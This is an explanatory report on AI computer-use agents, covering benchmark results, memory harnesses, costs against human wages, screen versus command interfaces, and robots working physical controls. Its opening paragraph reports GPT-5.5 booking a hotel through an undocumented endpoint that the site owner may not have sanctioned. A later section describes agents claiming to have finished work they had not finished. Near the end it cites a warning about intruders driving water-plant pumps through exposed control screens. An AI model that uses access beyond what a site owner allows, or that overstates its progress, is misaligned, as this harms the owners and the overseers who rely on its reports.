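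Some of these shortcuts bear on the old argument about human interfaces. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 booked the hotel room with the drifting advertisement. It read the site's source code, found the address where the page sends bookings, and sent its booking there directly. So a website with no documented API may still have an undocumented one that its own pages use. The reimbursement portal probably works like this too. An agent that can read a page's code can use a route that the four-step argument left out, although the site's owner may not have agreed to it.

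### Keeping the record outside the agent

Agents usually keep track of a task in the same growing record that holds every screenshot, click and passing thought. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, moved the important facts into a separate file and divided the work among three roles, all of which can use the same model:

1. A manager, which can't see the computer, reads the file and sets one small job, such as "enter the Menlo Park stay", with conditions for success.
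2. An executor starts with an empty memory apart from the job and the relevant facts, does the work and writes a report.
3. An auditor, which may look but not change anything, compares the computer with the conditions.
4. The manager updates the file from the audit, and the harness discards the executor's history.

In the reimbursement workflow, the file would list the account code for airfare as a fact and the accommodation document as something to produce. The manager marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. An executor's claim to have finished doesn't change the file until an auditor confirms it, which directly addresses the problem of agents stopping too soon.

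With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus finished nine of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows (8.3%), compared with three (2.8%) in XLANG Lab's run. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because the new harness also gave the model a command line and the earlier run had a different set-up. On a subset that Ma and colleagues put at 34 workflows, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3%, a gain of about five workflows. WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine screens and commands, provides better evidence because the team ran Qwen with and without the harness on the same underlying software. Its pass rate was 51.8% without the harness and 80.7% with it.

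The method looks better suited to retaining information than to noticing new events. The manager sees only audit reports, so it will miss a new email unless an executor or auditor happens to come across it or the manager makes checking the inbox a separate task.

In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its working memory fills up and search what came before, so it no longer depends on repeated summaries. OpenAI also says that Astra is better at taking in new requirements without dropping the original task, and that it asks questions when the answers could change the outcome. These abilities were missing from the June runs, but the announcement includes no test results for them on long screen tasks.

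### Scores since June

OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. It published only partial scores, so the comparable June figure is 54.8%, not the binary score of 20.6%. The comparison is still loose, because OpenAI used an August version of the test and only the workflows that run without internet access. Its table also lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and no score for Claude Fable 5.1.

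Binary scores exist for other models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Snorkel AI's leaderboard in late November 2026. Vellum, a software company, relays figures from Anthropic for Fable 5.1 on its blog.

| System | Binary | Partial | Version of the test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% | Not given | Snorkel AI |
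| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Not given | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Not given | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Not given | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Not given | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August, modified | Vellum, from Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | August, offline part | OpenAI |
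| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% | August, offline part | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August, offline part | OpenAI |

The leaderboard lists two scores for Opus 5 at the same setting, 13 points apart, without an explanation. The higher score doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 108 workflows, so that run may have left some out, or the score may be an average.

Anthropic's figures are probably too high, too. According to Steel.dev's *osworld 2*, a page that collects published scores, the company modified some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run. In that set of results, Opus 5 has a partial score of 75.4% and Fable 5 has 72.9%, up from 70.6% and 66.1% in Anthropic's earlier figures, so the modifications probably made the test easier.

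Even with those caveats, agents have improved a lot. The lower Opus 5 entry is still about eleven points above the best binary score from June. MiniMax's M3 finished 4.6% of the workflows in June, and its M3.1 Flash now finishes more than a quarter. By the same calculation as before, Opus 5's higher entry also met about 60% of the checkpoints in the workflows it failed to finish, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. But every model with a published binary score still fails to finish more than half of the workflows.

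### "Solved" and "far from solved"

People disagree about whether agents can now use computers. Those who think the problem is largely solved cite short tasks, where the best models score well above the 72% that human testers scored on the first OSWorld. OpenAI goes further, claiming in its launch announcement that Astra handles "the most demanding professional work", but by the company's own figures, Astra missed more than a quarter of the checkpoints in workflows of that kind. The announcement doesn't include the number of workflows Astra finished.

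Steelman Labs argued the opposite in July 2026. The company has an interest in the failure of today's agents, since it is developing an alternative with a separate fast component for operating the screen. It cites the 20.6% from OSWorld 2.0 and a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks with checkable results. It mainly objects that agents mostly avoid the interface, using enormous models to work around clicks that a person makes without thinking. It calls the attempt to fix this with larger models and more tokens "a dead end".

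Its two scores were soon out of date. In September OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra and 55.5% for Opus 5 on Agents' Last Exam, and in November Snorkel AI listed a best pass rate of 46.9% for a later version of the exam. The exam is also a limited test of screen use. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the exam's public tasks, and agents can do the rest with commands, code and APIs. On OSWorld 2.0, larger and newer models running the ordinary loop of screenshots and actions have kept improving, which suggests that this approach is not a dead end.

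The charge that the models avoid the visible interface is partly right. It fits GPT-5.5, which worked mainly through code, better than it fits Opus 4.7. The researchers found that the two models bypassed the interface in about a third of their combined runs, which is a lot but not most.

Steelman Labs has a better case on why agents fail. *OSWorld 2.0* labels 50 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs and 57 of Sonnet 4.6's as having trouble with reading or using what was on the screen, even though it says that the failures "are not about basic GUI control or coding". GPT-5.5 had such trouble in only 22, perhaps because it rarely used the screen. Steelman Labs also points to WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need ordinary reaction time and hand control. People complete over 95% of them, while models lag far behind, and a better memory would not stop an agent from clicking where an advertisement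 used to be.

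## What working through a human interface costs an agent

An agent that can file the taxi claim may still be a bad way to file it. If it takes ten minutes while the employee is at lunch, the delay doesn't matter to her. But if running the model costs more than the fare, she would do better to fill in the form herself. The old argument was about missing abilities, which stop an agent from doing the task at all. A slow or expensive agent can still finish the task, and how much the time and money matter depends on the alternative, which may be a person or a direct connection such as an API.

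Slowness or expense can keep an agent from completing a task, just as a lack of skill can. An agent too slow to catch a drifting advertisement never closes it, and nobody will pay for a task that costs more than it is worth. But an agent can become faster or cheaper without learning anything new about screens.

### Where the time goes

The time for a step goes on capturing the screen, calling the model, carrying out the action and waiting for the screen to settle. A task of $n$ steps takes

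$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(t_i^{\text{capture}} + t_i^{\text{model}} + t_i^{\text{action}} + t_i^{\text{wait}}\right)$$

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed these parts for Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. GPT-4.1 planned the actions and checked after each one whether it had worked, a step called "reflection". A smaller model turned the plan into coordinates. The table shows three of the ten task groups and does not list waiting separately.

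| Share of total time | Several applications | VLC media player | GIMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 1.2% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Planning | 51.8% | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| Reflection | 36.9% | 15.9% | 45.2% |
| Finding the coordinates | 3.3% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Clicking and typing | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Looking up similar tasks at the start | 2.9% | 8.9% | 0.7% |

Planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the time in every group. Operating the mouse and keyboard took almost none, so the agent was slow because it called a large model twice for nearly every click. The agent took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs to double spacing, which Abhyankar and colleagues expect a typical user to do in under 30 seconds.

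Late steps also took up to three times as long as early ones, because each call to the model included the screenshots and plans from all earlier steps. If the first step takes 20 seconds, the fiftieth takes 60, and the time rises evenly in between, all 50 steps take about 33 minutes, but the first 25 take only about 12. Halving the number of steps in this example would save well over half the time.

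Giving the agent the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot didn't reliably help. Generating the tree took 3 to 26 seconds, and including it could add thousands of tokens to every call. With the tree, the agent's steps fell from 49 to 17 on one GIMP task but rose from 21 to the limit of 50 on one LibreOffice Writer task. Each application was tested on only one task, so these differences could easily be due to the choice of task.

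Two graduate students worked out a short route through each of the 369 OSWorld tasks to find out how many steps were necessary. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as these routes. People also sometimes open the wrong menu when doing a task for the first time, so this isn't quite a comparison between agents and people.

The upper figure comes from a stricter standard, which counts several actions as one step if they need only one look at the screen. For example, clicking a cell, typing a formula and pressing Enter can count as one step. In LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, this grouping reduced the average route from 13.6 steps to 5.9. Agents such as the *CUA-Gym* models have since begun to group actions this way.

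### Faster, and still expensive

On the long workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 191 turns per workflow when limited to one action per turn and 103 when it could send several. The cost fell only from about $76 to $72.

| Model, with grouped actions where available | Cost per workflow | Turns | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 103 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 161 | 150,000 |
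| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 95 | 37,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22.30 | 253 | 185,900 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 327 | 70,800 |

Output can't account for most of GPT-5.5's bill. If it did, each million output tokens would have cost almost $700, whereas OpenAI charges $50 for a million from the newer GPT-6 Astra. The rest presumably went on input, mainly the screenshots and history that the model receives again each time it looks at the screen after an action.

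The test harness also paused for three seconds after each action. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per workflow when it took them one at a time, so the pauses alone added about 16 minutes. Waiting also accounted for 13.9% of all the actions that agents chose.

OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per workflow, compared with roughly 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while meeting more of the checkpoints. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 96 minutes, so Astra may already work faster than people do on tasks of this length. But OpenAI simulated the model times rather than measuring them, and the offline workflows they cover may be shorter. Customers can pay twice the price to run Astra up to twice as fast.

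### A comparison with a wage

If an employee costs her firm $40 an hour, a workflow that takes her 1.6 hours costs $64. GPT-5.5 costs much less than that and Opus 4.8 slightly more, but both often leave the workflow unfinished, and someone has to check their work.

Let $c$ be the model's bill, $k$ the cost of checking, $W$ the cost of doing the work by hand, $b$ the binary score and $p$ the partial score. If the employee starts again whenever the agent has failed, the expected cost is

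$$C_{\text{redo}} = c + k + (1-b)\,W$$

If she can keep whatever the agent got right and do only the rest, it is

$$C_{\text{finish}} = c + k + (1-p)\,W$$

The table assumes that checking takes 15 minutes and always finds the errors, and that an unmet checkpoint takes as much work to meet as any other.

| | Model's bill | Employee redoes failures | Employee finishes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | $64 | $64 |
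| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | $73 | $62 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | $91 | $68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | $96 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | $133 | $111 |

On these assumptions, none of the June 2026 agents clearly saved money, and the most capable one lost the most. The estimates are rough because they compare a median human time with an average bill. A wage of $100 an hour would put GPT-5.5 ahead in the last column, at about $131 against $160, but not in the middle one. The last column also makes MiniMax M3 look better than it should, because it leaves out the effort of finding the fifth of a workflow that an agent got right.

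The success rate matters as much as the price. An agent that finishes 44% of the workflows, as Claude Opus 5 did in its better leaderboard entry, saves $28 of the employee's time per workflow at $40 an hour, even if she discards its failures. It would pay for itself if its bill plus the cost of checking its work came to less than $28 per workflow. Ten agents can also work overnight, an advantage the table leaves out.

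### The same tasks with and without the screen

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that working through a screen adds delay and cost because a GUI agent often needs a series of actions where one function call would do.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, compared two groups of agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. One group could use only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The other could change the work only through a command-line interface (CLI), using typed commands that a tool called CLI-Anything had generated for each application. Both groups got the same instructions, starting files and checks, and neither could write its own code to get around the interface.

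| Model | Through the screen | Through commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1%, 456 seconds | 24.3%, 254 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9%, 346 seconds | 24.3%, 249 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1%, 245 seconds | 25.2%, 209 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2%, 188 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | – | 69.3%, 163 seconds |

Every model that tried both commands and the screen was faster with commands, but the agents completed far more tasks through the screen, mainly because the commands covered too little. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints, and of 80 failed command-line runs that the researchers examined, about 94% failed because a command was missing or didn't work as described. When the researchers repaired the commands, GPT-5.5's success rate jumped to 69.3%. They had used the checking programs to decide what to repair, so that rate is an upper limit,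 and a firm should expect less from a new set of commands.

Two of the tasks show what each route is good for. One was to draw a four-page diagram with named boxes and arrows. Every command-line agent created the pages and shapes directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. The other was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, an audio editor. The screen agents followed the program's menus and typed the labels, but the available commands couldn't reliably create them.

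*MCPWorld* (2025) found a similar gap. Agents completed 70.7% of its tasks through the screen, 53.2% through MCP, a standard way of offering commands to language models, and 75.1% with both available. In contrast, command-line agents in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) beat screen agents on phone tasks by 27 to 47 points and took about half as many steps. That comparison is lopsided because the researchers chose the 45 tasks to favour commands. The screen agents were also open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while at least one command-line agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

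The fairest test gives one model the same operations through a screen and through an API. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) did this with Google's Gemini Flash models on tasks from four competitions. Success rates through the two interfaces were within four points of each other, and the screen was ahead in two of the four competitions. When both interfaces offer the same operations, using the screen seems to lower a capable agent's success rate very little. The paper still predicts a difference in efficiency, which fits the times in the table.

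### Ten years of new releases

*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) offers evidence that interface design matters even to capable agents. The study kept the agent, tasks and checks the same and changed only the software release, using four releases each of six desktop applications. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted 255 tasks. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

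Agents did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and application. With QGIS, a mapping program, Haiku's success rate rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek's from 41% to 69%. One task asked for a map of countries coloured by GDP in bands of equal width. In QGIS 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven bands and build each one from poorly documented parts, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. Version 3.44 has a single operation that creates the bands from a given width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns and 36,000 tokens.

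The study shows that ordinary improvements for human developers can help agents too. It can't show that newer menus and buttons are easier for agents, because these agents never saw a screen and worked only through the programming interface that each release offers to developers.

Wu and colleagues credit the improvement to operations that are easier to find and that match what users want to do. Their measurements support this unevenly. DeepSeek spent 28% more turns exploring Writer in the newest release than in the oldest, even though its success rate rose.

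The team then built a system that explores an installed application and writes commands designed for agents. It took 17 to 36 hours per application. On a larger set of 368 tasks, DeepSeek solved 72.3% with these commands and 68.5% with the native programming interface. Adding ten commands for common jobs, such as laying out a map with its legend and title, raised the figure to 74.5%.

The purpose-made commands cut tokens per task from 84,400 to 22,600 but raised the success rate by only 3.8 points. On 368 tasks, a gain that small could be partly luck, although Haiku showed a similar one. DeepSeek did worse with the new commands in Blender and in FreeCAD, a design program, where many operations work only after the right object has been set up or selected. A better model helped at least as much as a better interface. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.4% of the tasks with the native interface.

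Being able to check the result helped agents that used commands as well as those that used screens. When the researchers told DeepSeek not to use any command that reads the state of the work, its success rate dropped from 72.3% to 60.3%. In one Blender task, it had to turn a chair to face a table. It rotated the chair by 180 degrees and got a message that the command had succeeded, but it left the chair facing the wrong way, a mistake that a person at the screen would have seen at once.

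### Usability rules for agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested screens in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*. They started from ten well-known rules by the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, such as keeping users informed and preventing errors. Some, like keeping the layout consistent, suit agents as they stand. Others were written for a human eye and hand. For example, a page may show its status only while the pointer rests on an icon, and an agent that works from occasional screenshots can miss it.

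The team proposed four additions:

- Keep important information visible, in a form that a single screenshot captures.
- Keep controls in the same place, with the same names.
- Provide an explicit button for going forward, going back and recovering at each stage.
- Offer short, step-by-step procedures instead of long help pages.

Researchers built pairs of interfaces that did the same things, one following Nielsen's rules and the other with additions. In one of the original interfaces, the user rotated an image by dragging it, while the revised version had buttons for rotating and moving it. With all four additions, the success rate of the open model Qwen3-VL rose from 13% to 59%. The success rate of an agent using GPT-5.4-Mini rose from 21% to 61%, and its average time halved.

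The gains would probably be smaller in real software, because the researchers wrote tasks that depended on the parts of the screen they had changed, and they tested fairly small models, which may need more help than stronger ones. When Zhou and colleagues added menu paths and other instructions to 176 screen tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, but its average time fell by a fifth. For capable models, clearer interfaces may mostly save time and money.

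Redesigning software for agents could make it worse for people. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human judges rated the old and new versions as equal for looks, layout and ease of use in most of their judgements. But they compared screenshots and sample sessions rather than working in the software for a week. An expert might well miss having a shortcut that a designer had removed to give agents a single clear path.

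### Why products leave the screen until last

Commercial products already favor faster, more reliable methods over operating the screen. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) describes how Claude uses "the most precise tool first". For tasks that involve Slack or Google Calendar, Claude uses a connector, a ready-made link to that service, and operates the screen only when there isn't one. Anthropic's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* lists the browser as a middle option, after connectors and before the screen. It explains that fetching Slack messages takes seconds through a connector but much longer, with more errors, through the screen.

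The reimbursement portal has no API, so Claude would skip the first option and open the site in a browser. For a specialised desktop program, it would use the last option, the screen. The screen is the slowest route but covers the most software, which is a good reason to keep it in reserve.

Privacy, security and reliability are also reasons to make screen control the last option. Claude takes screenshots to use an application through the screen, so it can see any private information that is open, even if it is unrelated to the task. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* called the feature "a fallback, not the default" and questioned whether it was reliable and secure enough for real work. It added that similar browser-only features had not been reliable enough to catch on.

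### The case for a screen that people can watch

If direct connections are faster, software companies could give agents their own interfaces and leave the screen to people, as *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* proposes for websites. Liu and colleagues prefer one interface for both, arguing that in most applications agents assist people, who need to follow the work, supervise it and step in.

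In the taxi claim, an employee who glances at the half-completed form can see that the agent has chosen "Hotel" and correct it with one click, because she uses the same form herself. With an API call, the same mistake would be in a message she never sees. CoAct-1's users had the same trouble when its code failed.

But few people will watch an agent for 40 minutes, and current products don't require it. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows by default so that the user can do other things. Watching is even harder when an agent groups its actions. Opus 4.8 averaged nearly five actions per turn on OSWorld 2.0, which leaves less chance to step in between them. An API can also log every request, while a screen shows only the present moment.

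A shared screen is therefore most useful at particular points, such as just before "Submit", and an agent can provide one without clicking through the whole form. It could enter the details through a fast connection, then open the completed claim in the ordinary window for the employee to read. This still requires a screen designed for people, but the agent has to operate very little of it.

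## Buttons, gauges and control rooms

So far the agent has acted through clicks and keystrokes, which reach a computer as data. Turning the handwheel on a valve takes physical force, which something in the same room has to supply. When the pressure in a water main is too low, an operator also has to read the gauge and work out which valve affects the pressure and which way it turns before turning the wheel. A machine can do one of these tasks well and fail at the others. For example, a motor bolted to the valve can turn it without measuring the pressure.

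### Reading a dial

A digital display shows its value in figures, so reading it is much like reading text on a screen. On a dial, the reader has to convert an angle into a number. If the scale runs from $v_{\min}$ at angle $\theta_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$ at angle $\theta_{\max}$, a needle at angle $\theta$ means

$$v = v_{\min} + \frac{\theta - \theta_{\min}}{\theta_{\max} - \theta_{\min}}\,(v_{\max} - v_{\min})$$

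On a pressure gauge marked from 0 to 10 bar, with a needle that sweeps through 270 degrees, each bar takes up 27 degrees. At 1.5 bar, the needle stands 40.5 degrees past zero. A model that misjudges the angle by 5 degrees is wrong by about 0.2 bar, which rarely matters. But many needles have a short tail opposite the tip, and a model that mistakes the tail for the tip reads an angle of 220.5 degrees, or 8.2 bar. It would then lower the pressure in a main that needs more.

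Analogue clocks pose a similar problem, with two hands to tell apart. On ClockBench, a 2025 test of clock reading, the leading models did far worse than people. Models have since become much better at locating things in pictures, as the ScreenSpot-Pro scores show, so the ClockBench result probably understates what current models can do. But reading a clock also requires measuring each hand's angle against a scale, which is a different skill from finding the hand.

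A bad reading is often easy to catch. The agent can photograph the dial again from straight ahead, and a pressure that jumps from 1.5 to 8.2 bar between two photographs is more likely a misreading than a real change. An electronic sensor beside the dial avoids misreadings of this kind because it sends the pressure as a number.

### Learning an appliance from its manual

A "+" button can add a minute on one oven and ten degrees on another. *RealAppliance* (2025) points out that earlier robots mostly operated appliances without using the manual, relying instead on common sense, which rarely matches how a particular appliance works.

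A team at the National University of Singapore built a robot system, ApBot, that starts with the manual instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals*, describe how it handles an appliance it has not met before:

1. A vision-language model, which takes in both text and images, reads the manual and lists the appliance's settings, its controls and what each control changes.
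2. Three detection programs search a picture of the panel for buttons, dials and printed labels. The model matches these to the actions in the manual. ApBot drops any action without a match, and every task that needs it then fails.
3. The model turns the user's request into target values, such as high power and two minutes, and leaves the other settings open.
4. The model chooses the functions to use, and ordinary code works out the presses. Going from 1 to 5 takes four presses of "+".
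5. After each group of presses, ApBot checks the result and corrects its description of the appliance if the value is wrong.

The description is a state machine, a set of rules that gives the appliance's next state for each action. Some actions, such as "Menu", always lead to the same state. Others, such as "+" and "-", raise or lower a setting by one step.

Manuals are often vague about the size of that move. Suppose one says only to adjust the timer to the desired level, and the user wants 30 minutes. If ApBot assumes steps of one minute, it presses "+" thirty times. But this timer moves in steps of ten minutes and returns to zero after 60, so it has seven positions. Thirty presses take it through all seven four times and then two steps further, to 20 minutes. ApBot sees the wrong value, presses through the whole range to learn how the timer behaves, and makes a new plan that needs only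 three presses from zero.

Pressing through the whole range of settings is a harmless way for a robot to learn about a timer, but on a gas burner or a pump it could do damage before the robot had learned anything.

The team tested ApBot on 300 instructions for 30 simulated appliances, including rice cookers and washing machines. It succeeded significantly more often than vision-language models that chose each press themselves, and the models fell further behind as the instructions involved more settings. Without its checking, ApBot did about as badly as a model working directly from the picture.

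The researchers traced 15 of the 18 failures they examined to a wrong description of the appliance or the goal, and the other three to errors in matching actions with controls. The main difficulty was therefore knowing how the appliance worked and what the goal was, at least when the simulator carried out the presses.

The simulator also reported results in words, such as "time is set to 30 min", so ApBot did not have to read them from the appliance. *RealAppliance* points out that a robot in a real kitchen gets no such report. Its benchmark uses real manuals and simulated appliances whose appearance changes as the robot operates them. ApBot did, however, have to work from camera images when the team connected it to a robot arm and three real appliances. On an induction cooker, for example, it had to select the hot-pot mode and set the power to 2,000 watts. Three appliances are enough to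 demonstrate the method but too few to estimate its success rate reliably.

### Getting a finger to the button

To press a button, ApBot measures the button's surface in three dimensions, positions its gripper tip almost perpendicular to it, and moves the tip one millimetre past the surface. The system has no sense of touch, so it can't detect whether a stiff button has gone down. It also can't operate touchscreens, open doors or insert plugs.

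People have been building robots to operate lifts for years, and Zhang and colleagues cite an arm made in 2010 to push lift buttons. A more recent demonstration comes from CaP-X, a research framework in which language models control robots by writing code. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a video in which the model is told to take the lift down. It splits the task into pressing the button, lowering the arm and driving in, and uses programming and mathematical tools to press the button. The video does not show how often this works.

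Better figures exist for robots doing household and factory jobs, a few of which resemble operating a panel. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It did very well with a toy piano and an abacus. But none of the nine models got any laundry into a washing machine, and they put a total of five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials.

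Robots persistently struggled to grasp objects. Every time a robot succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. Operating a control panel is much more like pressing a piano key than handling a loose shirt, because the key stays in place and needs only a push. So a robot might well be able to start a washing machine even if it can't load one.

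A cockpit has many such fixed controls around one seat. KAIST, a South Korean university, designed the humanoid robot PIBOT to fly from that seat without changes to the aircraft, and demonstrated it in a flight simulator in 2023. A simulator can test whether a robot follows the procedures and finds the right switches, but real flight adds weather, vibration and much higher stakes.

### Language models on robot arms

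Early systems used a language model only for planning. SayCan, which Google researchers released in 2022, could break cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to carry them out. GPT-6 Astra can also specify the exact positions for the gripper, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. An OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture, with good results after five rounds.

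Nvidia researchers measured this ability on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They gave Astra no extra training on robot data. The results appear in unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026):

| Controller | Success rate | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, in a continuous coding session | 74.8% | About $36.40 per success |
| Astra, choosing movements directly | 66.3% | About $1.96 per success, 18.56 seconds per decision |
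| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a specialised robot model | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5, a specialised robot model | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision |

The best specialised model on the test's leaderboard had 51.0%, although Nvidia didn't run that model alongside Astra.

An 18-second pause makes little difference when operating a valve that stays where it is, but it is too long for catching a lift whose doors close after ten seconds. Anthropic found a related weakness in Claude Opus 4.7 when it tested the model with a robot dog. With some practice, people steering the dog by hand could nudge a beach ball back to its starting point, because they saw at once when the ball went off course and adjusted the next push. Claude struggled to make such quick corrections.

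High scores also depend on which tasks a test contains. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark whose simulated part has 42 tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and struggled with those that needed precision. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths, so a few more precision tasks could have put another model first. Operating a panel takes both knowledge and precision, but a panel with large buttons depends more on the general knowledge Astra has.

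Astra has also controlled physical robot arms. In an experiment described by Laurente-Ticong, Robocurve, which tests AI models on such arms, had Astra stand three bottles upright. The task tested manipulation rather than the operation of a control panel. Astra first succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave it tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands without waiting for a new model response each time. Astra succeeded in all ten of its next attempts, the median time fell to four minutes, and the average cost dropped from $164.34 to $12.72. The model was unchanged, though ten attempts is a small sample. The models tested in CaP-X also did better with ready-made commands designed by people, and the command-line experiments on desktop software showed that an agent's performance depends heavily on the commands available to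 it.

Industrial work needs far more than ten successes in a row. A robot that operates a control 200 times a day with a 98% success rate fails about four times a day. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* says that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and that a dusty factory makes it harder still. Before Astra's release, Epoch AI judged robots too unreliable at the harder tasks for widespread commercial use. Robots already working in warehouses and deliveries do simpler jobs, for which purpose-built systems are good enough.

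Price is becoming less of an obstacle to using humanoid robots. The average cost of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. But a motor that turns a single valve will probably remain cheaper than a robot with hands.

### A device that poses as a keyboard and mouse

Some equipment has a screen and buttons but doesn't let anyone install an agent. Its owner may still be able to plug in a keyboard. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) presents a toolkit that uses this kind of connection to let an agent operate the machine. "HID" stands for human interface device, the standard that keyboards and mice use to communicate with computers. The hardware, which costs less than $30, captures the machine's video output and passes it to an agent on a second computer. A small circuit board then sends the agent's choices back as keyboard or mouse input.

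The target machine needs no additional software or API, because it receives input as if a person were typing. HIDAgent has to pause between commands, for example for a tenth of a second, because the machines mishandled input that arrived faster than a person could produce it.

Pointing is awkward because a mouse reports how far it has moved, not where the pointer is. The toolkit sends the pointer to the top left corner by moving it farther up and left than the screen allows. It then makes two movements a known distance apart and compares the pictures to work out how mouse movements correspond to pixels.

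Bigham connected the device to Android, iOS, Mac and Windows machines and tried two agents, one using Claude and the other using models that ran entirely on the second computer. Both completed some steps of ordinary tasks, such as opening a new note with a given title, but did badly on large desktop screens. These were informal trials without success rates. Newer models are much better at finding controls on large screens.

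Someone has to plug the device in, passwords still apply, and many computers require permission before they accept a new keyboard. Phones needed some settings changed first. Once those conditions are met, computer-use agents can operate a machine that had seemed to need fingers, using the clicks and keystrokes they already produce.

### Control rooms run from a screen

In many waterworks and power stations, motors already turn the valves. The operator works at a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows the pumps, valves and tanks with their current readings. When she selects a valve and presses "Open", a controller starts the motor. An AI agent with access to the screen therefore doesn't need hands to open a valve.

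In December 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency warned water utilities that intruders could use HMIs exposed to the internet to view a plant's operations and make unauthorised changes. The agencies reported that pro-Russian hacktivists had used HMIs that year to push pumps and blowers at water facilities beyond their normal operating limits. The warning concerned human intruders, but an AI agent using the same screen would have the same controls.

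An agent with access to the controls may still use them poorly. HMIs have specialised symbols, and each plant has its own layout. Agents have had trouble with specialised icons and unfamiliar desktops, so a high score on office software is weak evidence of skill in a control room.

Industrial equipment also responds slowly. Suppose the pressure takes two minutes to rise after a valve is opened, and an agent checks the screen every ten seconds. It opens the valve by 10%, sees no change, and opens it by another 10%. After a minute and a half the valve is fully open, and the effect of the first adjustment still hasn't appeared. Trying again when nothing happens is a good way to recover from a missed click on a web page, but it makes matters worse here, where an experienced operator would know to wait.

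### Asking someone to press it

An agent without hands can also send someone a message such as "Please turn the red handwheel clockwise until the gauge reads 4 bar, then send me a photograph." A person who agrees turns the wheel and reads the gauge, and already knows much of what the agent would otherwise have to explain.

Anthropic's robot dog experiments divided labour in this way. In the original experiment, teams of employees worked with or without Claude, and one task was to operate the dog with the manufacturer's handheld controller. Anthropic left out that task when it later had Claude work alone, because Claude couldn't use a physical controller. Claude did write a program for steering the dog, and a researcher checked that it worked.

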